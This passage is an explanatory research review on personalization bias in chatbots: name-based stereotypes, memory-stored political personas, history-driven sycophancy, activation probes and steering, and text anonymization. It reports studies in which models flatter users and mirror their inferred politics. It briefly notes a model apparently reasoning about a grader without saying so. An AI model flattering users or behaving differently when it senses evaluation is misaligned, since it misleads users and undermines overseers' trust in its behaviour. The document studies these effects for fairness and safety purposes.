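Eloundou and colleagues studied what they call first-person fairness, which is fairness toward the person using the chatbot rather than toward people a system ranks, such as job applicants. They took 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had made between late 2023 and early January 2024, and generated new answers as if the users had different names. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

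GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers to the same request, one written for a user with a typically female name and one for a user with a typically male name. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, who would get which answer. The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o which answer belonged to which name. In an earlier version where they did, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the labels.

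Two answers can also fit a stereotype by chance. Suppose someone asks for project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Let the model choose education with probability *w* for women and *m* for men. A random pair fits the stereotype (education for the woman, engineering for the man) with probability *w*(1 − *m*), and reverses it with probability (1 − *w*)*m*. Eloundou and colleagues' measure is the difference between the two:

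*w*(1 − *m*) − (1 − *w*)*m* = *w* − *m*.

If the model chooses education half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype, but the net rate is zero. If it chooses education 60% of the time for women and 50% for men, the net rate is 10%.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate was below 0.1% for all six models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. It was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on all 66 task types. In GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as ordinary ones, so chance explains little of what the judge flagged.

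GPT-4o mini's answers to men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality, and other differences were slight. The judge picked the woman's answer as using simpler language in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. For stories, it picked the woman's answer as more likely to use female pronouns for the main character in 52.7% of comparisons.

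Racial stereotypes were generally rarer. Exceptions included restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. But the judge was less reliable at detecting racial stereotypes. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender, compared with 0.75, 0.67 and 0.34 for comparisons of white users with Asian, Black and Hispanic users respectively.

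The effect of a name depended on how ChatGPT had stored it. In GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name was in memory as when it was in custom instructions. One possible reason is that custom instructions came with a message that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. If so, developers can reduce a cue's effect without removing the cue.

Training also reduced the effect. On 19 sets of prompts, mostly from tasks chosen because they showed bias, versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning produced stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times as often as the final models. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found little change between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in how the models judged African American English. Training may reduce bias from an obvious cue such as a name more than bias from dialect, but the two studies measured different things.

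The main limitation is that Eloundou and colleagues changed only the name and kept each request's original topic and style, so the study measures what the name adds to those cues. If the wording already suggests that a woman is writing, a man's name may not undo that inference. The study also doesn't show whether a model agrees with a user's presumed opinions, because the judge looked for stereotypes.

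Swapping the name in a prompt can miss the effects of writing style. In an informal test of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, a request for a book recommendation drew more romance novels when it included a smiley and two exclamation marks, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. When asked afterwards, the models usually guessed that a woman had written the cheerful version. But a cheerful message might call for lighter books whoever wrote it, so the guess may not have caused the recommendations.

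### OpenAI's later tests

OpenAI has continued to test for name bias, and included a first-person fairness evaluation in its system card for GPT-5.5, a document describing the model's safety testing. It describes the current version of the evaluation in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. The user gives a typically male or female name, the model greets them, and the user asks for something such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o again judges whether the differences between answers reflect harmful stereotypes.

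The test has over 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini often showed bias on them. OpenAI considers them about ten times harder than ordinary requests, so it divides each model's score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use.

That adjustment may not suit every model, because prompts that exposed stereotypes in GPT-4o mini may miss different ones in GPT-5.6, which would make the newer model look fairer than it is. The scores also aren't comparable with the 2024 rates, which came from a much broader set of requests. The current test covers gender but not race, and it doesn't test names stored in memory because the user gives their name in the conversation.

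### Political personas in ChatGPT's memory

Names carry little information about politics, but Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's personas included opinions on four political issues. The researchers stored these opinions through memory or custom instructions, then asked their questions in new chats. An opinion from one conversation could therefore affect an answer in another.

Some answers went well beyond the stored opinions. When the Republican-leaning persona with custom instructions asked for three things that would improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and securing borders, although the persona had said nothing about religion or immigration. The Democratic-leaning persona got suggestions about climate change, human rights and education for girls.

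Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for every persona. This fits Timoneda's finding that most systems gave climate sceptics and non-sceptics nearly the same answer, although Timoneda asked whether humans cause climate change.

The study also measured word overlap between pairs of answers by dividing the number of distinct words that appeared in both answers by the number that appeared in either. The table shows the average over the questions.

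| Answers compared | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Democratic-leaning and neutral | 0.31–0.32 |
| Republican-leaning and neutral | 0.25–0.26 |
| Democratic-leaning, memory and custom instructions | 0.30 |
| Republican-leaning, memory and custom instructions | 0.23 |
| Republican- and Democratic-leaning, same method | 0.24 |

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take the first two rows as a sign that ChatGPT's default answers lean left. But the two sets of answers for the Republican-leaning persona had no more in common with each other than with the Democratic-leaning answers, so word overlap is a poor measure of whether an answer suits a persona's politics.

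Chance is also hard to rule out. The researchers asked six of the eight questions only once per condition. They asked the other two, about recent events, on two different days, and ChatGPT's choice of news stories changed considerably between them, even for the same persona. The church programmes are a striking example of ChatGPT inferring unstated opinions from stated ones, but measuring how often this happens would require many repeated answers. All the answers also came from GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

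### Two weeks of real conversations

To get histories from real people, Jain and colleagues had US college students use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of whatever they normally used. The final sample was 38 students; 17 described themselves as liberal, 10 as moderate and 11 as conservative. Each student had one continuous conversation with the chatbot and wrote 90 messages on average. Including the replies, the conversations averaged 34,416 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest had over 116,000.

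The researchers first tested whether a history makes a model more reluctant to criticize the user. They adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, choosing stories whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The rewritten stories left out details such as gender, so any of the students could plausibly have sent them. GPT-4o counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

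Each model answered without history, with a student's conversation, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that conversation. The first column below shows the percentage of sycophantic answers, and the others show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No history | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
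| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

Jain and colleagues also gave the models unrelated, machine-generated conversations of the same length, with no personal details. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Comparing a real history only with no history would therefore overstate how much the models respond to the user, as with names in Tonneau and colleagues' study. Llama's results are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the artificial ones, and the researchers excluded those cases.

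The memory profiles are also hard to interpret, because the models received them with a prompt that asked for a personalized answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. Giving a model another person's profile with the same instruction would help separate the two. Models became more agreeable in this test, but showed no sign of adapting to a particular kind of person. Their sycophancy had no significant relationship with the students' gender or politics, or with how well the models had judged the students' personalities.

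### When models mirror a user's politics

Political mirroring did depend on what the model could infer. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, including abortion, immigration and taxes. For each issue, a student saw two answers from the same model in random order, one written with the student's conversation history and one without. The student rated how closely each answer matched their political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

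The models also wrote a paragraph guessing each student's political views from the history. The student rated the guess on a four-point scale from very inaccurate to very accurate, or reported that the model had made no guess. Students found GPT-4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. Both models declined much more often to guess students' politics than their personality, probably because everyday requests reveal less about politics.

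When a model made no guess about a student's politics, the chat history had no significant effect on how closely its answers matched the student's views. Each extra point in the student's rating of the guess's accuracy raised the match by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Students who called the guess very accurate therefore rated the answers closer to their views than students whose politics the model didn't guess, by about 0.4 points with Claude and 0.24 with GPT-4.1 Mini. These shifts are modest on a four-point scale, but nobody had told the models to consider the student's politics.

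A vague description can seem accurate to many people, which weakens the accuracy ratings as evidence. People of any political view may agree that they are "practical and concerned about fairness". Asking students to rate descriptions written for someone else would show how much of the apparent accuracy comes from vagueness.

The statistical analysis also doesn't rule out another explanation, because it allows the accuracy rating to affect only the answers written with the history. If students who rated the guess generously also tended to rate political answers generously, that habit could appear as an effect of the history. A more convincing test would check whether the gap between each student's two ratings grew with the accuracy of the guess.

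Students rated the two answers differently in 48% of pairs. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that the history often changed how well an answer reflected the student's views. But the models' settings allowed some randomness, so two answers written without any history would also have differed. Having students rate such pairs would show how much of the 48% is due to chance.

It is also unclear which cues the models used. The conversations covered coursework, recipes and personal problems, but some dealt with political leaders and world affairs. Any student who stated an opinion during the two weeks gave the model an explicit cue, and the researchers didn't separate these statements from indirect cues. The results suggest that models mirror a user's politics more when they can infer them, but don't show that models can infer them from recipes and coursework alone.

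## Measurements of the model's internal picture of the user

Jain and colleagues asked a model what it had inferred about a student, but such self-reports are unreliable. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can instead look for the inference in the model's activations. They can also change the inference there without changing the text, which Jin and colleagues considered infeasible in 2024.

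### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them, and after each one it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of 4,096 numbers. To build a linear probe, researchers record such a list, *h*, for many texts whose writers' attributes they know. They then fit a weight for each number, and a constant *c*, so that the weighted sum separates the groups. A gender probe might guess "woman" if

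*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *c* > 0

and "man" otherwise. Together the weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the probe's score for "woman".

Steering changes the activations while the model is running, by adding a multiple *α* of a direction *v*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Suppose *h* has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and *c* = −0.6. The weighted sum plus *c* is 0.5, so the probe classifies the user as a woman. Subtracting the weights from *h* gives (1.2, −1.3, 0.9) and lowers the total to −0.39, so the probe now classifies the user as a man, although the prompt is the same. If the model's answer changes too, the answer depends on something that lies along the direction of the weights.

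A probe alone can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A nationality probe might score well by detecting British spelling, even if no later layer uses the spelling or the nationality. Steering activations along a direction gives causal evidence, but a strong push can produce activations that no real text would cause. The direction may also represent something other than the user. For example, a direction that makes answers mention women more often could represent the subject under discussion.

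### Probes for gender, age, education and class

In 2024, a Harvard-led team designed a dashboard to show chatbot users what a model assumes about them and give them some control over those assumptions. According to *Reading Between the Prompts*, the researchers trained probes to read the user's presumed demographics and steered the model toward a chosen demographic group.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a workshop paper from the same group, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this "user model" affects answers. They used mediation analysis, splitting the path from cue to answer into two halves. For the first, they varied the user's gender, age, education or socioeconomic status in the conversation and measured how the probes' readings changed. For the second, they steered the activations while several open models answered 120 requests. They report that steering had the same effects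 as giving the user's details in the prompt. When they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items a model suggested also changed gradually.

ChatGPT and Llama played the users in these conversations, which is a weakness because a probe trained on them might learn how ChatGPT imitates a woman rather than how women write. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary category after finding that the generated conversations confused it with sexual orientation. To check the rest, they applied the gender probe to Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender, and it was right 89.5% of the time without further training. The poster doesn't give the share of men in that sample, so this accuracy can't be compared with that of always guessing the more common gender, but the result suggests that the probe learned more than ChatGPT's mannerisms.

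The probe may also be detecting stereotyped interests rather than gender, since the invented users mostly revealed their gender through such interests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, avoided this problem by training probes only on explicit statements of users' attributes. Their 2,500 examples included other people with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that the probe had to pick out the speaker's. They then applied the probes to users who mentioned only a name, a job or a hobby.

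The probes still worked. For Magistral, a French model with 24 billion parameters, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. When users named their occupation, the gender reading followed the share of women in that occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Readings of social class followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. In OLMo, whose training text is public, the gender readings for jobs and sports also matched how often the training text linked those jobs and sports to women, with correlations of about 0.8.

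These results show that a hint such as "I'm a nurse" moves the activations in much the same direction as "I'm a woman". The evidence that this movement shapes advice is weaker. Steering along the gender direction changed the first name that a model predicted for the user, and steering along the race direction shifted its answer about the parents' country of origin between Nigeria and France. But these questions are about the user, so the model has to use whatever it represents about the user to answer them.

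For career advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed the cue instead. GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but it gave stereotyped advice when a memory note mentioned a sport. When the sport was typically male, 82.7% of its recommendations were stereotypically male jobs. For typically female sports the figure was 62.5%, which is the share of male jobs according to the text but seems to be the share of stereotyped jobs according to the chart's caption. On either reading, GPT-5 recommended different jobs depending on the sport. Its activations aren't public, so the study could only change the cue and can't show that an inferred gender caused the difference.

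Probes can also measure how a single edit changes the model's internal picture of the user. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 520 pairs of messages, with the messages in each pair differing in one feature. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding one emoji changed the probe's gender reading more than any other edit tested. The pattern across cues and attributes was similar in three other models, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The emoji result is consistent with the informal test in which cheerful punctuation led to more recommendations of romance novels, though neither experiment links the probe's reading to the recommendations.

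### Stereotyped interests against a stated identity

*Reading Between the Prompts* tests what happens when a user's interests conflict with their stated identity. The study gave Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B 14,000 conversations built from templates. Each conversation began with an introduction, which sometimes stated the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, followed by six rounds of questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These items were either neutral or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

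When users stated no identity, stereotyped items had a large effect on some probe readings. Gemma's probe labelled 98.8% of users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, up from 7.4% with neutral interests. Llama's figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The inference sometimes showed in answers to less direct requests. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop in a story about "a cultural festival from my culture".

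Stating an identity reduced the effect but did not always prevent it. Llama's probe still assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the user's interests were stereotypical of a different gender. The effect was stronger in Gemma. For users who said they were white or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe chose the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and the stated group only 24–39%. Gemma's answers to indirect requests also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

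Two features of the method make these readings less certain. Before each reading, the experimenters inserted the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute. Like a direct question, this could prompt a guess the model would not otherwise have made. The probes were also trained only on short introductions, and some became unreliable in longer conversations. With neutral items, the probes kept reading "no information" for OLMo and mostly for Llama, but the readings for Gemma grew more random, and the age readings for both Gemma and Llama drifted toward "child". The evidence that models have no default demographic profile of the user is therefore stronger for OLMo than for Gemma.

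The study then used the probes' weights to correct the models. Steering toward the identity the user had stated worked well. That group became the model's most probable completion of the inserted sentence in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the steering was too strong, the model answered with only the group's name. Steering toward "no information" for users who had not stated an identity mostly failed, and answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. Blinding would need steering toward "no information", because it aims to leave the model with no view of who is asking.

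### The source of a shift in film recommendations

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) measured the model's activations and its answers in the same conversations. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of five-turn dialogues in which the assistant's topics stayed fixed and only the user's cues changed. Cues included a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" and a question about playground games. Each of the nine conditions (Black, Asian and white; male and female; child, adolescent, adult and older adult) had a matched neutral dialogue. Every dialogue ended with a request for five films.

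The study tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model's recommendations shifted significantly in four to seven of the nine conditions. Cues that the user was Black or a child shifted recommendations in all five models, while cues that the user was white shifted them in none.

To find where in the network the effect arose, Yan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see which layers carry the difference in output. They did this separately for each model and condition, so the study doesn't point to one location that all models share. At the selected layers, they computed the size of the difference between the two dialogues,

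*s* = ‖*h*(cued) − *h*(neutral)‖ / ‖*h*(request alone)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. They then correlated *s* with the change in the films.

The correlation between changes in activations and changes in recommended films reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama. For Black cues it was between 0.49 and 0.85 in every model, depending on how Yan and colleagues measured the change in films. For adults it was mostly near zero, as were many of the changes. A positive correlation is unsurprising, since two dialogues that differ more in content should differ more in both activations and recommendations. Yan and colleagues accept that they can't separate identity from topic. Someone who has just mentioned Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because of the subject, and they don't claim that the model first infers the user's race.

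When dialogues contained cues to two attributes, the films in the answers shifted 28–38% less than the sum of the shifts for each attribute alone, a result similar to what Fu and colleagues found for political identities and opinions. A weighted sum of the activation differences for each attribute reconstructed a good part of the difference for both together. For race and gender in Llama, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, so some of the shortfall may already be present in the activations.

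The causal test removed a direction instead of adding one. Yan and colleagues averaged the activation differences for an attribute, scaled the result to a direction *v* of length 1, and replaced the activations with

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*v* · *h*)*v*,

where *v* · *h* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. With *α* = 1, this deletes the component exactly. With *α* = 5, the highest strength they used, it reverses the component and makes it four times as large, which is closer to steering the model the other way than to hiding the cue. At that strength, removing the race direction in Qwen3-8B lowered the share of films tagged as race-stereotyped by 9 to 13 percentage points, while a random direction changed almost nothing in the comparison they report. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

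The table shows five of the 18 combinations of model, cue pair and target. Changes are in percentage points of the recommended films.

| Model and cues present | Direction removed | Films matching that attribute | Films matching the other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −13.0 | −10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Gender | −3.9 | −0.3 |
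| Llama-3-8B, race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and age | Race | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Stereotyped films became significantly rarer in only seven of the 18 combinations, and films matching the other attribute stayed as common in only three of those seven. For the combinations reported in full, Yan and colleagues chose the intervention strength that worked best for each, so those results are on the favourable side. They report that removal beat an instruction to ignore demographics by up to 9.2 times on Qwen3-8B. That comparison uses the distance between film descriptions, which also rises when the intervention disturbs the recommendations in general, and it divides by the instruction's effect, which was close to zero.

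### Political leaning

These demographic attributes relate only indirectly to sycophancy. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a representation of political party in Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The model was right 64.4% of the time when asked for the author's party, while a probe reached an AUC of 0.945. If the probe's scores for each party follow a bell curve, the separation Tam reports corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 83%, still well above the model's 64.4%.

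Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. That is probably true, but the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled tweets, while the model had no examples. Congress has only 535 voting members at a time, so tweets by the same person probably appeared in both the training and the test data. The probe could then have recognized some politicians by their habits, as the trained classifiers may have done with prolific users in Lee and colleagues' study.

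The probe did little better than chance in the earliest layers, and its accuracy levelled off from layer 14. Tam steered the model at layer 18 while it completed 150 unfinished sentences. Given "Medicare for All would", the model promised fairer coverage when steered left and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. The rightward completion also attributed an invented quotation to a real Republican congressman. When asked for the best places to move to in the US, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered in one direction, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered in the other. Its advice about cars and home energy hardly changed.

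Not every answer changed as expected. When pushed to the political right, the model completed a sentence about repealing Obamacare with a warning that costs would rise for people with existing illnesses. Tam describes the changes as systematic and gives examples, but does not count how many of the 150 changed as predicted.

Deleting the direction also left a partisan slant in some answers, perhaps because the model doesn't represent party along a single direction. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that models represent other aspects of a user, such as their knowledge and intentions, in small groups of directions. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) applies similar steering to a model before and after instruction training, and argues that the training leaves the partisan structure intact.

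The steering direction came from politicians' tweets, and the prompts were sentences for the model to finish, with no user involved. The experiment therefore shows that the direction controls the slant of the text the model writes. Tam also claims that the model infers the user's party and answers to match. That claim would need evidence that a conservative user's messages move the activations along this direction and that deleting the direction restores the ordinary answer. Jain and colleagues' student conversations would suit this test if someone repeated the study with an open model.

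### Larger and closed models

The open models in these experiments have between 1 and 24 billion parameters. Developers of frontier models can examine their own systems, and Anthropic does so with a natural language autoencoder, which produces sentences instead of scores. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so researchers don't have to choose an attribute in advance.

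In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-8B with blog posts by writers of known age and English essays by speakers of nine native languages. They used 32 different prompts to ask Qwen for the writer's age group or native language. With almost every prompt, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Like the gap in Tam's study, this suggests that a small model extracts information about a writer that it fails to report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so larger models may report a larger share of what they can infer.

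The descriptions often contain false claims, and even accurate descriptions have the same limitation as a probe. Bazzani and Mossing cite research in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

They also report that, during the training of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers used the method to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model's output didn't acknowledge it. They don't report any sign that the model had inferred anything about the grader beyond its presence, such as its identity or opinions.

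## What remains when identity is removed or text is rewritten

Steering changes how a model represents the user without changing the text. Blinding normally means editing the text before the model receives it. There are four levels of editing, each removing more of what the user wrote than the last.

| What the editor does | Cues that go | Cues that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes explicit statements | A stated party, age or job | Names, places, dialect, topics, opinions |
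| Replaces names and other identifiers | Names, towns, employers, dates | Dialect, slang, topics, opinions, experiences |
| Rewrites the style | Spelling, dialect, punctuation, sentence habits | Topics, opinions, experiences, specialist knowledge |
| Changes the content | Revealing topics, opinions and details | Whatever the request can't do without |

Removing personal details from a text is hard because people often reveal the same fact twice. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who was nine when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. Either detail reveals the writer's age, so an editor has to delete both to hide it.

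### Masking names, places and dates

In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could still infer personal attributes after identifying details were removed from the Reddit profiles they had collected for *Beyond Memorization*. They ran the comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft Azure and replaced the places, people, organizations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money it detected with asterisks. They also masked words such as "husband". GPT-4 then guessed the five attributes that the tool covered: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. Its accuracy on location was still about 55%, down from about 86%, with every place name the tool had detected masked.

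The table shows GPT-4's accuracy by how hard human readers had found each attribute to infer.

| Difficulty | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking roughly halved accuracy where writers had more or less stated the attribute, and usually lowered it much less where readers had to infer it. Level 4 is an exception because its answers often depended on something readers could look up, such as a local event, and the tool would remove the event's name. At level 5, accuracy fell by one label out of 13.

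A tool that masks place names can still leave clues to where a writer lives. In one comment, the writer mentions walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. "Left shark" is the nickname of a performance at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the comment reveals where the writer lived even though it names no place.

Deleting the name from a résumé usually leaves other cues to the applicant's identity, such as languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used these cues to turn 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 versions, each hinting at one of four ethnicities and one of two genders in Singapore. They tested 18 models and report that such details can materially affect hiring outcomes. The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Asking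 the models to explain their choices could make the bias worse.

### Rewriting the style

Desai and colleagues also tested paraphrasing. After removing direct clues such as bylines, affiliations and links to personal pages, they had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style less identifiable while preserving content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author of every version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two rewrites.

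| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Public reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

(The public reviews are the 700 or so for which a model gave a valid answer on all three versions, so the original scores are higher than for the full set.)

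After the texts were rewritten, both models succeeded over 60% less often on private reviews. On papers, Argon succeeded about a fifth less often. Opus 5.5 named an author of 41 of 118 papers before rewriting and 37 after. This drop of about a tenth may be due to chance, since Opus's accuracy varied between 21.6% and 25.6% when it judged a sample of unchanged texts three times.

The difference is probably because a paper's methods and citations point to the few people who do that kind of work, and a faithful rewrite keeps those details. The subject of a review gives much less information about the reviewer, so style probably contributes more. But the private reviews came from only six people, and one or two with distinctive habits could account for much of the fall. The fall may be smaller on public reviews because some cite the reviewer's own work, and a rewrite that preserves content should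 keep those citations. About a third of Opus's correct answers on the full set came from reviews with such self-citations.

Rewriting also gave little protection to well-known writers. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus rated very familiar, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterward. Desai and colleagues did not rewrite the ICML reviews, so nobody knows how far Fable 5.2's 55% would fall after rewriting.

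Argon had no information about which features had identified each author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, propose including that information in the rewriting instructions. A model first explains why it attributes the text to a particular author, and its explanation becomes the instructions for the rewrite. They report that this makes authors less identifiable while preserving the meaning. Some of the suggested changes, such as replacing specialist terms or shifting the thematic emphasis, alter the content as well as the style.

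Prose written by a model can carry cues too. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found linguistic signals of gender in German résumés written by every family of language models it examined. German has extra room for such signals because its grammar marks gender. Replacing a person's style with a model's may therefore leave some cues in place.

### Why content survives

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the content, so any cues in the content stay by design. Suppose 100 people could equally well have written a text. Its style is 10 times as likely to come from the true author as from any of the others, and its content is 50 times as likely. If the two are independent, the probability of the true author is

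(10 × 50) / (10 × 50 + 99) ≈ 83%.

A perfect rewrite of the style removes the factor of 10, which leaves the true author with a probability of 50 / (50 + 99), or about 34%. Changing only the content leaves 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%. Rewriting the style can therefore cut accuracy a lot and still leave the true author far more likely than anyone else.

Inferring attributes such as location and occupation probably depends on content even more than inferring authorship does. In the 2024 study, Staab and colleagues ran Dipper, a paraphrasing model, on the Reddit profiles they had collected. It reduced GPT-4's accuracy only slightly but damaged the text considerably.

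### Editing the content and what it costs

The method that Staab and colleagues propose instead sets one language model against another:

1. The first model guesses the writer's attributes from the text and explains its guesses.
2. The second model receives the guesses and removes, blurs or generalizes the details behind them.
3. The first model tries again on the edited text, and the cycle repeats.

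They tested this on 426 of the Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final reader. It guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original text and 66.3% after the Azure tool had processed it. When GPT-4 played both roles in the editing, the figure fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Five rounds of GPT-4 editing without feedback protected the text less than two rounds with feedback.

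The comparison with Azure makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the profiles also have labels for sex, education and relationship status. The 2023 test left these out because the Azure tool didn't support them. No editor could bring the score to zero, though, because a reader can guess some attributes by chance when they have only a few possible values.

A person's city or state is easier to remove from text than their country. After three rounds of editing, GPT-4 could identify the city in 1.3% of cases and the state in none, but it identified the country in 46.1%. Staab and colleagues explain that references to a city or state are usually more specific, so an editor can find and remove them. Many weaker cues can point to a country.

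A model can also infer something about the writer from a text's topic after the editor has removed every direct reference. In one example, the writer discusses which shade of lipstick to wear, and the model correctly guessed "female" with all mentions of the writer's sex gone. Staab and colleagues are unsure whether such a text counts as anonymous, because the guess relies on a stereotype and not on anything the writer revealed. For blinding, how the model arrived at the guess matters little if the guess changes the answer.

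Fifty people compared edited versions of synthetic comments with the originals and scored how well the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.79 after one round of editing, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three, so each extra round increased privacy but lost some meaning. The Azure versions, which were masked with asterisks, scored only 0.47, partly because asterisks make a short comment hard to follow.

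A writer can cut an identifying detail from a forum comment without defeating its purpose, but a question to a chatbot often depends on such details. Someone asking how to make a hook turn has to mention the hook turn, even though it suggests they are in Melbourne. Losing details can also change medical answers, as it did in *Same Illness, Different Voice* when models rewrote patients' accounts.

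Staab and colleagues acknowledge that edits that keep GPT-4 from inferring personal details might not stop a more capable model. Stronger models are also better at editing, so newly edited text could stay about as well protected, but someone who edited a text in 2024 can't update the copies that newer models read.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling a model to disregard the user's identity would avoid these drawbacks, because the text could stay as it is. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can follow such an instruction. They used GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is current.

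Their first test used 65 scenarios in which someone must make a decision about a second person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion. They varied the second person's race and gender, and also wrote a blinded version that mentioned neither and used "they". For each version, they measured the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers were from their answers to the blinded version.

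| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
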